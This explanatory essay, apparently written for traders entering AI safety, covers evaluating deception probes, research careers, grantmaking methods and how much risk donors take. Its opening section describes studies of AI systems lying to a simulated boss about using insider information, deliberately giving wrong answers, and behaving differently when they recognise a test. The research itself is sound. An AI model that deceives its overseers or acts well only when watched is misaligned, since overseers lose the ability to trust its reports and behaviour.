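Traders eventually find out whether a strategy makes money. To score a deception probe, a researcher has to know which answers were deceptive, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field lacks examples that anyone can label with confidence. The paper is about strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to make someone believe something false to bring about some outcome. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model could also have learned to give false answers in certain situations without trying to mislead anyone.

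In one popular test, a model plays a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives the model a chance to lie. But the prompt also gives the model an elaborate character to play, and Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a lie told in character is a real attempt to deceive. The probe that scored 0.874 in a new setting was tested on a version of this scenario, so it may partly have been detecting role play.

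In another test, the prompt asked for a single-letter answer to a biology question, and the user claimed that a correct answer would help them build a bioweapon. Google's Gemma model often gave a wrong letter, followed by an explanation that the error was deliberate. A simple scoring rule would label this answer deceptive, even though someone trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to add the explanation.

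A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the person who wrote prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, probably had. Its answer was very often AI safety researcher or machine-learning engineer, which it rarely gave for prompts from real users. A trader's orders similarly move the price, but the trader's profit already includes that effect. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the researcher may measure its behaviour accurately and still learn little about how it will behave in use.

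Some researchers avoid part of the problem by looking for statements that a model has reason to know are false, whatever its intentions. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of this kind and found that the probes transferred well to AI agents pursuing hidden tasks. They acknowledge that this approach avoids many but not all of the difficulties that Smith and colleagues describe.

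### Fast feedback and research taste

*Telling FIBS* takes an approach close to a trading desk's. The researchers collected more data, trained more powerful probes, and measured how much the scores improved. Smith and colleagues think the main obstacle is designing good tests of deception, and that earlier researchers have not always appreciated how hard this is. If they are right, someone who gets a new AUROC every ten minutes could spend months improving a score that measures the wrong thing.

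Smith and colleagues aren't against quick experiments, such as asking Gemini to guess who wrote a prompt. They also accept that machine learning methods developed on simple cases have often worked on harder ones. But researchers would still need convincing examples of the harder cases to check whether this had happened with deception.

Choosing questions worth studying requires research taste. 80,000 Hours says that people who lead empirical projects need more of it, along with a stronger grasp of theory, while those who carry out the projects need to be very good programmers. Running experiments faster doesn't necessarily help researchers learn sooner whether they chose a good question.

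A trader may also have learned to drop any idea that takes too long to test. This is usually sensible in trading, because there are other trades to look for. But some important safety questions are slow or impossible to test directly, such as whether a model would deceive people only when it predicted that it was very unlikely to be caught. Researchers then need theory to work out what evidence would be relevant, or what would have to be true inside the model for a probe to work.

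The trader can avoid optimizing the wrong metric by testing the labels before testing the probe. Two people could label 100 answers as deceptive or honest without seeing each other's labels. If they often disagree, a better probe won't help, and the trader should work on the definition of deception or choose another question. Agreement wouldn't prove that the labels are right, since both people could mistake role play for deception.

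### What a trader has to learn first

Quants who already train neural networks have the least to catch up on. For people who are less prepared, 80,000 Hours recommends learning Python, linear algebra, calculus and probability, and then deep learning. It has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year.

It also includes two tests of whether someone is ready. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview engineers who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours, if their interests matched the team's. At ten hours a week alongside a trading job, 300 hours would take about seven months. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted people who could, within a few weeks, write a complex new feature for a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. These tests are several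 years old, and AI coding tools have probably made both easier to pass.

Traders also need to learn how language models behave, which is harder to do from a textbook. Smith and colleagues warn that a test that works on one model may not work on another, because the second may interpret the same prompt differently. A trader used to checking financial data for stock splits would have to learn to check transcripts for signs that the model was role-playing, confused or wrongly following an instruction.

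Theoretical work requires different preparation. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does such work, was open to hiring people with no research background. It looked for creativity, broad knowledge of maths and computer science, and experience of proving theorems, designing algorithms or formalising concepts. It also wanted people who had already thought a lot about AI alignment, which most traders probably haven't done.

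Few traders have published their research. A trader has to convince only a few colleagues that a study is sound, and after that the profits matter more than the write-up. A safety researcher has to convince strangers, who need to see the method, the failed variants and preferably the code. Publications also help applicants get into PhD programmes, and the vast majority of research leads have a PhD. 80,000 Hours estimates that getting into a top-20 machine-learning programme takes something like one workshop paper as first author and one major conference paper as third author. A trader without publications will usually find it easier to start by contributing to someone else's project.

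A good first project for a trader would be to reproduce a published deception probe and then test it on a scenario its creators didn't use. The trader could write down a predicted score beforehand and publish the result with a list of every variant they tried. Even if the probe fails, other researchers will learn where it stops working, and an employer will have something to judge besides a trading record.

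## Using trading methods to make grants

The best-looking of a hundred grant applications, like the best-looking of a researcher's hundred probes, has probably been lucky as well as good. The researcher can score the winning probe on new answers the same day, but the grantmaker has to pay first and may wait years for results, so they have to make most of the correction for luck before paying.

### Estimating what a grant is worth

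A trader starts with a market price and looks for reasons it might be wrong. AI safety projects have no market price, so a grantmaker has to choose a unit and estimate their value from scratch. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* describes one attempt to do this. A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods relative to one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. One of the goods was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared their values, so the answers could be converted into dollars per researcher. The median of the 50 usable answers was $125,000.

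Suppose a fellowship asks for $400,000 to train ten researchers, and the grantmaker thinks half of them would have entered the field anyway. The grant would add five researchers, worth $625,000 at the survey's price, or about $1.56 for every dollar spent. If nine of the ten would have entered anyway, the figure falls to $0.31. The grantmaker now knows to ask the applicant how many would have entered anyway, which is probably more useful than having the $1.56 estimate.

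The blogger warned that survey answers varied widely and recommended the prices only as a very rough starting point. One commenter worked out that respondents valued a five-point improvement in American AI policy no more highly than thirteen technical academics, and found this implausible because the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another noted that $100,000, the blogger's rounded price, was four to five times what MATS spent to add one participant. That comparison may overstate the value of funding MATS, because the survey asked about a typical graduate. The next person MATS admits may be weaker, and will often have spent hundreds of hours preparing at someone else's expense.

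### Correcting the estimate

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who take their estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 purely through luck, as with the best of several worthless probes. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the highest estimate then more often belongs to the best option. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected the figures for this last point, which came from a faulty simulation, but the pattern held.

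The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, and to move unreliable estimates further. Suppose typical grants do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1, and the grantmaker's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2. For a proposal estimated at 6,

corrected value = 1 + [1² / (1² + 2²)] × (6 − 1) = 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.

The proposal is still twice as good as a typical one, but the grantmaker had estimated it to be six times as good. An estimate that high isn't unusual, since the highest of a hundred such estimates would average about 6.6.

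If every estimate is equally unreliable, this correction affects only how much to give and whether to fund a proposal at all, not the ranking. The ranking can change when the grantmaker understands some proposals better than others. Suppose a second proposal, from a group the grantmaker knows well, has an estimate of 4 with a standard error of only 0.5. Its corrected value is 3.4, so it moves ahead of the proposal estimated at 6.

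This looks unfair to newcomers, whose estimates are nearly always less reliable, and it could easily lead a funder to support the same groups every year. But a newcomer's true value is also more uncertain, so the funder can learn more from a small first grant, just as a trader learns from a small live trial.

The grantmaker also has to estimate the 0.2. One way is to have two colleagues score the same proposals without consulting each other. If their errors are independent, the correlation between their scores is the weight to give either score. In practice both colleagues have read the same polished application and may make the same mistakes, which would make the correlation too high. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published a similar method in 2007, notes that his paper and Smith and Winkler's both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method estimates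 the average and spread of the true values from the whole set of options, then uses them to correct the estimate for each option.

A grantmaker can also correct too much. The calculation assumes that true values follow a normal distribution, in which only about one grant in 3.5 million would be worth 6. Many people in AI safety think the best projects are far better than this distribution would imply. Suppose one grant in twenty is worth 6 and the rest follow the original distribution. A proposal estimated at 6 has about a 42% chance of being one of the exceptional grants, and its corrected value is 3.7. The size of the correction therefore depends heavily on how common exceptional grants are, which nobody has measured.

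### Sizing the grant

A grant, like a trade, can be good at one size and wasteful at another. Suppose the first dollar to a group does 2 units of good, further dollars do steadily less, and money beyond $400,000 does nothing. If the grantmaker's other options do 1 unit per dollar, the grant should be $200,000, because at that point the group's next dollar also does 1 unit. A grantmaker who believed the uncorrected estimate of 6 would give $333,000, and the last $133,000 would do more good elsewhere.

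*Concave and convex altruism* explains what diminishing returns imply for a funder choosing between two causes. If both produce the same good from the same money, giving each half the budget is better than giving everything to one. This doesn't hold when a project needs a minimum amount to work. Half of a research manager's salary may buy nothing, for example, and in that case the grantmaker should fund one project properly instead of two inadequately.

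### Proposals that other funders declined

Other funders have often seen a proposal first. If they turned it down, the grantmaker faces adverse selection, like a market maker whose offers are accepted mostly when they are too generous.

Suppose a third of proposals are good and worth 3 units per dollar, and the rest are worth nothing. Another funder accepts 80% of the good proposals it reviews and 20% of the poor ones. The table shows what that funder's rejection implies about a proposal the grantmaker hasn't read yet.

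| What happened before | Chance the proposal is good | Expected value per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| No other funder saw it | 33% | 1.00 |
| One funder reviewed and declined it | 11% | 0.33 |
| Two funders declined it after independent reviews | 3% | 0.09 |
| Two funders declined it, but the second copied the first | 11% | 0.33 |
| One funder declined it, but rejects half of all proposals without reviewing them | 25% | 0.75 |
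| One funder declined it as outside its remit | 33% | 1.00 |

If the grantmaker likes the proposal and is as accurate as the funder who rejected it, the two reviews cancel out and the chance that the proposal is good returns to 33%. That is a good reason not to assume that a proposal is strong because one grantmaker likes it after another funder has turned it down.

The last two rows matter a great deal in AI safety, where funders turn down proposals for many reasons besides quality. The work may be in a category that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund, or a reviewer may have had to stand aside because of a conflict of interest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly recommends grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn to make, tells past applicants that its evaluators change each round, so different people with different opinions will probably read a new application. An unfilled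 budget can even be a good sign. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn was providing, for other donors to consider, so a group on that list had impressed the evaluators and still had room for more money.

Unlike a trader, who can't ask competitors why they didn't buy, a grantmaker can ask other funders why they rejected a proposal. Grantmakers should do this, ideally after writing down an independent estimate, because once funders start repeating one another's opinions, five rejections may contain no more information than one.

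Funders can also pay for the same work twice, or each wait for someone else to pay. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants ran rounds at the same time, they counted early grants that a group had already received toward the amount Lightspeed recommended. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since begun offering matching pledges, which promise a group extra money in proportion to what it raises from others. A donor whose $100,000 attracts another $100,000 should count the second $100,000 only if the group wouldn't have received it anyway.

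### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's system

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's "S-process" (S for simulation) is the most elaborate attempt to put these ideas into practice. Critch, a former Jane Street trader, developed it with Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

The funder first chooses a group of evaluators, called recommenders. For each application, each recommender states the value of the first dollar, the point at which further money becomes useless, and the shape of the curve between them. The recommenders then meet several times to argue about their disagreements and revise their curves. The funder draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much money to entrust to that person's judgement. An algorithm gives $1,000 to the recommender whose next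 dollar the funder values most, and that recommender's curves determine which application receives it. The algorithm repeats this step, with the values falling as money is allocated, until the money runs out, but the funder makes the final decision on the grants.

Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to group A at 10 and the first dollar to group B at 5, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $200,000 for A and $100,000 for B. With $160,000 to allot, the algorithm gives A the first $100,000, because up to that point A's next dollar is worth more than 5. It splits the other $60,000 equally, so A gets $130,000 and B gets $30,000. If a second recommender has already given A $100,000, the algorithm splits the first recommender's money evenly and B gets $80,000. Multiplying all of one recommender's values by ten would not change the grants, since the algorithm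 never directly compares different recommenders' values.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, twelve recommenders worked in three tracks: a Main Track, a Freedom Track for ways to stop AI from concentrating power, and a Fairness Track for ways to use AI to help the disempowered. Any recommender could fund any application. The fund also averaged the recommenders' curves to create an artificial recommender. The figures come from the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

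| Who recommended the money | Estimate beforehand | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track, six people | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track, three people | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track, three people | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Artificial average | none | $3.58 million |
| Whole round | $10–20 million | $34.33 million |

About $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges. The largest recommendation was $2.04 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, followed by $1.64 million for the AI Policy Institute and $1.61 million for MIRI. Two of the Main Track's recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, but nearly all of MIRI's recommended funding came from the Freedom Track. In an earlier round, recommenders with a conflict of interest could answer questions about a group but not fund it. Such conflicts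 are hard to avoid in a field this small if evaluators are to know the work. For 2026 the fund planned to distribute $20–40 million, including separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

Traders will recognise the practice of valuing the next dollar separately from the average one, but so will anyone who has studied economics. The system also lacks trading's strongest source of discipline, because recommenders don't lose money when they overvalue a project.

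The algorithm's inputs can also be rough. In that earlier round, which distributed $9.6 million, some groups got six- or seven-figure grants after very little investigation. One recommender thought the best applications were probably worth many times more than the others, yet nobody entered numbers that far apart. Because the algorithm turns these inputs into exact amounts, the result can look better founded than it is.

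The same recommender noticed that the system rewards groups that ask for a lot. In the sizing example, the group that could usefully spend up to $400,000 deserved $200,000. If it persuaded the grantmaker that it could use $800,000, its grant would double to $400,000 even though its work was no better. The algorithm also gave a boost to groups that accepted matching pledges in 2025. This is a sensible way to reward outside fundraising, but it gives applicants another thing to optimize for.

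Public companies rarely change their plans to suit one trader's model, but a charity may change its plans to suit a funder that provides most of its budget. Applicants learn which kinds of project, vocabulary and evidence succeed, so after a few rounds the funder's measure becomes a less reliable guide to the work. A grantmaker can ask a group for a smaller and a larger budget, and what it would cut from the larger one. If the grantmaker funds the larger budget, it can check a year later how the group spent the extra money.

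### Harmful projects and the keenest funder

In the S-process, an application needs only one keen recommender, which helps unusual projects that a committee would reject. However, this means the algorithm gives the most weight to the highest of several estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies to evaluators as well as to proposals. If six people judge a worthless project and their errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.27.

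For a worthless project, this only wastes money, but some projects do harm. A safety group might publish a method that helps companies build more dangerous systems, or run a campaign that turns politicians against regulation. Suppose such a project has a true value of −1, and any of six funders will start it if their own estimate is above zero. Each funder has a 16% chance of making that mistake, but the chance that at least one does is 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The funders who declined can't stop it, whereas a trader who is too optimistic about a share mostly loses the firm's own money.

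If four of the six had to agree, the harmful project would go ahead less than 1% of the time. A project with a true value of +1 would still get funded about 94% of the time, so the rule seems to block few good projects in this example. It would block more of the good projects that most people misunderstand, and giving every objector a veto would block more still. A compromise is to let one person fund ordinary projects, but seek agreement when another informed funder thinks a project would do serious harm and can explain how.

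The fund has struggled with this problem. A rule in the earlier round kept a grant off the public list if any recommender objected. The recommenders unanimously agreed to give up this right because they wanted the list to be complete and didn't want people to read silence as approval. One of them later suggested letting recommenders enter negative values that the others could see. The artificial average added since then gives some weight to consensus, but it determined the allocation of only about a tenth of the 2025 money, and a project with one enthusiast can still get funded without it.

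### Regranting

A funder can also delegate whole grants through regranting, which gives selected people their own budgets in the hope that they will know promising researchers whom a central office would never meet. Trading firms delegate in a similar way when they give each desk capital and a limit on losses. The FTX Future Fund, paid for by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, ran a large regranting programme in 2022. Regrantors chose the projects, and the fund's staff checked them mainly for serious risks and conflicts of interest. FTX collapsed that November, so the programme lasted less than a year, which was too short to learn which regrantors had good judgement. A trading firm would move capital to its better desks, but a grant funder can only move money to its better regrantors after it has seen some results.

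The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something similar with "speculation grants". Trusted individuals approve early payments, which most groups receive within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months. Recommenders in the full round then evaluate the same groups. In 2025, speculators had already paid about $6.7 million to groups in the round, and only $0.59 million of that exceeded what the recommenders later thought those groups should receive. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had received about $434,000, but the recommenders later settled on $289,000.

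The comparison behind this apparently good record seems to leave out groups that received no recommendation, and any bad mistakes would be among those groups. Agreement between speculators and recommenders who move in the same circles also isn't evidence that the projects worked.

### Finding out whether the grants worked

Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to measure AI safety organisations' results directly in an annual comparison for donors, published from 2016 to 2021. Larks likened the task to GiveWell's work on health charities and a securities analyst's work on investments. Larks compared each organisation's research output over the year with its budget, and its savings with its planned spending to show how urgently it needed money.

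*Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praised Larks for drawing conclusions about the direction of the field and where to donate, which it called much harder than summarising a year of papers. But an obvious weakness of output per dollar is that a donor who counts papers, or even reads them all, still has to guess whether they made any AI system safer, whereas stock analysts can eventually compare their forecasts with a company's profits.

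Larks later explained that the reviews had become a huge and rather painful amount of work, and that it was never clear how many people they helped. Larks therefore had the same trouble with feedback as the organisations under review. Other writers published *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, and said that, unlike Larks, they weren't mainly trying to direct donations. They referred would-be donors to specialist funders.

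A grantmaker can get some feedback sooner by writing forecasts into each grant decision, such as a 70% chance that the group hires two researchers by June, or a 30% chance that another lab uses its method within eighteen months. Comparing thirty such forecasts with the outcomes would show whether the grantmaker is overconfident, although not whether hiring the researchers was worthwhile. Rejected applicants are harder to learn from, but some will find money elsewhere, and the grantmaker can look at what they did with it.

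When results arrive, a funder should compare them with the corrected estimate. The proposal that looked six times as good as a typical grant should turn out about twice as good. A funder who remembers only the original estimate will think the group has failed, and may cut off a grant that is doing better than most. A trader can make the same mistake with a strategy that earned less than its backtest, but the trader can compare the strategy with the market price of the alternatives.

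### The case for expert review

These calculations may distract grantmakers from reading proposals carefully. In conventional expert review, several people who know the subject read a proposal, criticise the method and decide together whether to fund it, often without estimating its value per dollar. They may notice that an experiment can't answer its question, which grantmakers can't learn from a curve, and they can suggest a better experiment.

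The optimizer's curse is a reason to spend more on expert judgement. If the grantmaker's estimates err with a standard deviation of 2, the best-looking of a hundred proposals will have an average true value of about 2.1. Correcting the estimates for the curse doesn't change which proposal ranks first. But averaging four equally good, independent reviews halves the error and raises the top proposal's average true value to about 2.8, a gain that few changes to an allocation algorithm are likely to match.

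Real reviewers are less independent than that, and experts in AI safety disagree about what is useful. Someone who has spent ten years on one approach may be a poor judge of competing ones. Giving more weight to experienced respondents also barely changed the prices in the blogger's survey. But that survey asked about broad classes of goods, such as think tanks and journalism, and experience probably matters more when a reviewer is judging a single experiment.

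A former trader who joins a funder is therefore most useful after the experts have read the proposals, when someone has to correct the estimates, compare different kinds of projects and decide where the next dollar should go. The recommenders in the earlier round didn't have enough time to read the proposals, and one of them wanted to pay people to investigate every applicant before scoring began.

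## Deciding how much risk to take with other people's stakes

Even after carefully estimating a project's value, a grantmaker has to decide how large a chance of failure to accept. Gamblers face a simple version of this problem when they choose how much to bet, and in the 1950s John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a formula for it.

### The Kelly criterion

Suppose a gambler can bet on heads at even money, as often as they like, with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Each bet gains 20% of the stake on average, so a gambler who cared only about expected wealth would bet everything on every flip. After ten flips, they would have a 0.6% chance of having any money left.

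The Kelly criterion instead makes wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of their wealth each time, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. About 60% of a long series of flips will be wins. Logarithms turn the repeated multiplication into addition, so the growth rate per flip is

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This is highest where its slope is zero:

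0.6 / (1 + f) = 0.4 / (1 − f), which gives f = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

The gambler should therefore stake 20% of their current wealth, which will typically grow by about 2% per flip. For any even-money bet with a chance p of winning, the same steps give f = 2p − 1. If the gambler stakes 40%, g is −0.0024, so their wealth typically shrinks slightly even though every bet is in their favour. At that size, a win followed by a loss leaves 1.4 × 0.6 = 84% of the starting wealth, and wins aren't frequent enough to make up the difference.

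The table shows the results of 100 flips for gamblers who start with $100.

| Share of wealth staked | Typical growth per flip | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $450 | $724 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $749 | $5,050 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $78 | $220,000 |
| 100% | total loss | $0 | $8.3 billion |

Average wealth keeps rising with the stake because a few very lucky gamblers win enormous sums. So the Kelly criterion doesn't show that larger stakes have a lower expected value. It suits people who care about what will probably happen to their own wealth.

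### What people did with the coin

*Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2017) reports an experiment in which 61 people played this game for real money. Most were economics and finance students or young professionals at finance firms. Each started with $25 and had half an hour to bet on a simulated coin that they knew had a 60% chance of landing heads. They could bet any amount they had on either side and keep their final balance, up to $250. They learned of the limit only when they placed a bet that could take them to it.

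In the researchers' simulations, someone who staked a constant 10–20% of their balance had about a 95% chance of reaching the limit. Only 21% of participants reached it, even counting everyone who finished with at least $200, and 28% went broke.

Eighteen participants bet their whole balance on a single flip, some of them on tails. Two thirds bet on tails at least once, and those who did so most often were more likely to do it after a run of heads, as if tails were due. Quite a few thought they should bet more after a loss. The average stake of 15% of the player's balance sounds sensible, but people swung between betting far too little and far too much. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion, and it didn't seem to help two of them, one of whom had only broken even after about 100 flips.

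Losing $25 matters much less than losing one's savings, so some participants may have bet recklessly for fun, but that doesn't explain betting on tails. The experiment is fairly good evidence that studying finance doesn't teach people how much to bet, but most of the participants were too young to show what years on a trading desk would teach.

Trading firms cap positions and limit how much a desk can lose, rather than leaving each trader to decide how much risk to take. Each bet is a small part of the firm's capital, so within those limits a trader can be nearly risk-neutral, which means ranking bets almost entirely by expected value. The firm is more cautious with its capital as a whole. Haghani and Dewey mention that James Simons, who founded the quantitative hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, reportedly used the Kelly formula, under which a bettor never stakes everything unless a win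 is certain. A trader who moves to a grantmaking organisation may keep the habit of taking every favourable bet but no longer have anyone setting limits.

### Why a donor might take more risk

Most people would be foolish to bet their savings on a coin that wins 51% of the time, because losing a home hurts more than gaining a second one helps. Money given to help others is different. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argues that sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor doesn't feel ten times as happy about it. He concludes that altruists can choose riskier careers and investments than other people would, and earn the higher average returns that come with them.

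The argument also assumes that the donor provides a small share of a cause's funding. If other people give the cause $1 billion a year, a donor who turns $100,000 into $200,000, or loses it all, changes the total by 0.01%. The next dollar does almost as much good in either case, so doubling the donation doubles the good it does. Such a donor should accept any bet that raises the expected size of their donation.

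Sam Bankman-Fried, who left Jane Street and founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, took this argument much further. In an April 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that doing good has no diminishing returns, because "more good is more good". He accepted that a donor could run out of good ways to spend money, but thought this would probably take at least $100 billion. He therefore thought altruists should try to "hit home runs".

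Bankman-Fried said he had reasoned this way when he founded FTX. He already had a successful trading firm. He was more optimistic about the exchange than anyone else there, but gave it only a 20% chance of any success. The biggest exchanges were making perhaps a few billion dollars a year, though, and a fifth of that was still a lot of money. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, suggested that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for someone spending the money on themselves, but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried completely agreed. 80,000 Hours has since added a notice to the transcript saying it no longer endorses him as an example to follow.

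### Double or nothing

The economist Tyler Cowen had already asked Bankman-Fried that January whether a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total happiness they produce, should be risk-neutral about the welfare of society. Bankman-Fried felt very strongly that they should (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, 2022).

Cowen then asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the second Earth was somewhere humanity would never have settled anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know the odds. Setting those doubts aside, he didn't reject the game. When Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

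The arithmetic supports both of them. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by 22%. But the chance of having anything left after ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840, and in that case there are 1,024 Earths.

A Kelly bettor would stake only 2% of their wealth at these odds. But the Kelly criterion protects the typical outcome, and Bankman-Fried cared about the average, so this doesn't refute him. Anyone who rejects the game has to reject either his rule of maximizing the average or the assumptions behind the numbers.

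Some philosophers reject the rule. In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, Lara Buchak argues that giving extra weight to bad outcomes, or disliking reliance on unknown probabilities, can justify splitting donations between causes. A donor with the first attitude might treat a 51% chance of winning as though it were only 26%, and would then refuse to play Cowen's game. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that expected-value reasoning gets into serious trouble when an outcome could be infinitely good. But people who accept the rule for ordinary decisions can still find many faults in how he applied it.

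### Where the argument breaks down

A donor who provides much of a field's money faces the same diminishing returns that limit the size of a single grant, so doubling their money won't double the good it does. Suppose other donors give a field $1 billion in total, and one more donor can bet their whole contribution on double or nothing. The table shows the lowest chance of winning at which the bet is worthwhile. In the middle column, the good done is assumed to rise with the logarithm of total funding, so 10% more funding makes the next dollar about 9% less useful. In the last column, the same increase makes the next dollar only about 4% less useful.

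| The donor's contribution | Chance needed if returns fall quickly | Chance needed if they fall slowly |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| $1 billion | 63% | 55% |
| $4 billion | 73% | 59% |

Only the smallest donor should take a 51% bet. Charity funders still disagree about how quickly returns fall in practice, but the two largest donors should decline the bet under both assumptions.

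80,000 Hours introduced Bankman-Fried to its listeners as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist projects and projects aimed at the long-term future. The small-donor argument therefore applied less to him than to almost anyone else. He based his $100 billion estimate on a comparison of his wealth with all the world's problems, but he also planned to fund fields far too small to use billions of dollars well at short notice.

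Small donors can cause the same problem together. Suppose 100 people each provide 1% of a field's money, and each bets it all, double or nothing, on a separate coin with a 51% chance of winning. The total will almost certainly end up between about 80% and 125% of its original size. If all 100 bet on the same coin, the field has a 49% chance of losing everything.

This is a concern in AI safety because so many of its donors hold AI shares. Lewars (2026) reports in *Most donors get risk wrong* that semiconductor and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value in July. Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares in April, but they kept so many that buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted. Keeping them has paid off so far. But if AI shares collapse, most of these donors will become poorer at the same time, just when an extra dollar would be most useful. Lewars advises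 them to sell some shares and diversify, even though they will have less to give if the price keeps rising. A donor who earned their money in trading can afford somewhat more risk, provided they don't invest their savings in AI companies.

In the double-or-nothing argument, a loss also counts as zero, which leaves out any harm to other people. If organisations have hired staff and signed leases because a foundation promised them money, losing that money does more harm than never promising it. With a 51% chance of winning, the bet gains 2% of the stake on average. It loses 49% of the time, so if each loss also did harm worth just over 4% of the stake, the average gain would disappear.

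Many people also think it wrong to gamble with what belongs to others without asking them, even when the odds are good. A trader's counterparty has agreed to the trade, but FTX's customers had not agreed to let anyone gamble with their deposits. Similarly, Bankman-Fried's willingness to play Cowen's game would not have meant that everyone else on Earth had agreed to it.

A loss that can't be undone deserves more caution because it removes the chance to learn. Suppose an even-money bet has an estimated 51% chance of winning because it is equally likely to be a good bet that wins 61% of the time or a bad one that wins 41% of the time. Someone who stakes everything now gains 2% on average. Someone who first finds out which bet it is can take only the good one, and gains 11% on average. Even a person who doesn't mind risk should wait if waiting does little harm and they expect to learn something.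 When a bet is small and repeatable, people can learn by making it, so they have much less reason to wait.

Finally, nobody knows the odds of a real decision to within a percentage point. If the chance in Cowen's game were 49% instead of 51%, ten rounds would lower the expected number of Earths by 18%. A Kelly bettor can also misjudge the odds. If a gambler stakes 20% because they think a coin will land heads 60% of the time, but it actually does so 55% of the time, their money won't grow. Staking 10% would still produce growth of about 0.5% per flip at 55%, though it gives up a quarter of the growth if the chance really is 60%.

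In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bankman-Fried said there was under a 10% chance that he would end up giving away less than $1 billion. By November FTX had collapsed, and nearly all the money he planned to give was gone. One outcome can't prove that his estimate was too low, but he had admitted in the same answer that he didn't know how to think about such extreme cases. Someone who doesn't know how to estimate the chance of ruin shouldn't choose a strategy that depends on that chance being small.

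### Karnofsky's warning

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky raised a more general objection in a 2022 essay, before FTX failed. He argued that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are very sure you have chosen the right thing. People who want to do the most good disagree about what "good" means and can't measure it reliably. If they pursue their best guess without restraint, they will probably damage things that turn out to matter.

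Someone who searches hard for the plan with the highest estimated value will tend to find plans whose harms were left out of the estimate, just as a trader who runs too many backtests will tend to find strategies that did well by chance. For example, lying to a donor may look worthwhile if the estimate includes the money raised but not the lost trust.

Karnofsky thought at the time that effective altruists mostly avoided this trap, and he attributed this to their good judgement and moderation rather than their ideas. After FTX collapsed, he said he would keep most of the essay but make the part about avoiding the trap less reassuring.

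A donor can heed his warning and still fund a project that will probably fail, as long as they refuse to lie or break the law for it. But the warning does count against the view that a large enough expected benefit can justify dishonesty or violating other people's rights. Strict utilitarians may reply that a complete calculation would include the lost trust. That is true in principle, but people rarely have a complete calculation, and someone who badly wants to go ahead is less likely to notice what is missing.

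### The case for bold grants

Many grants meet the conditions that Bankman-Fried's larger bets did not. The post *When the downside is limited and the upside is not*, which credits trading lore for some of its ideas, argues that a wide spread of outcomes is attractive when the possible loss is small and the possible gain is very large. Unless the research is dangerous, a grant to an unknown researcher can lose only the money and some of the researcher's time. If the grant succeeds, it may be worth many times its cost.

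Lewars thinks most donors take too much risk with their wealth, which they keep in one volatile share, and too little with their donations, which go only to the most heavily proven charities. He suggests putting about 70% of donations into well-evidenced work, 20–30% into funds that make many risky grants, and up to 10% directly into long shots. He runs a fund for global health projects that are partway to being proven, and admits that this gives him an interest in donors following his advice.

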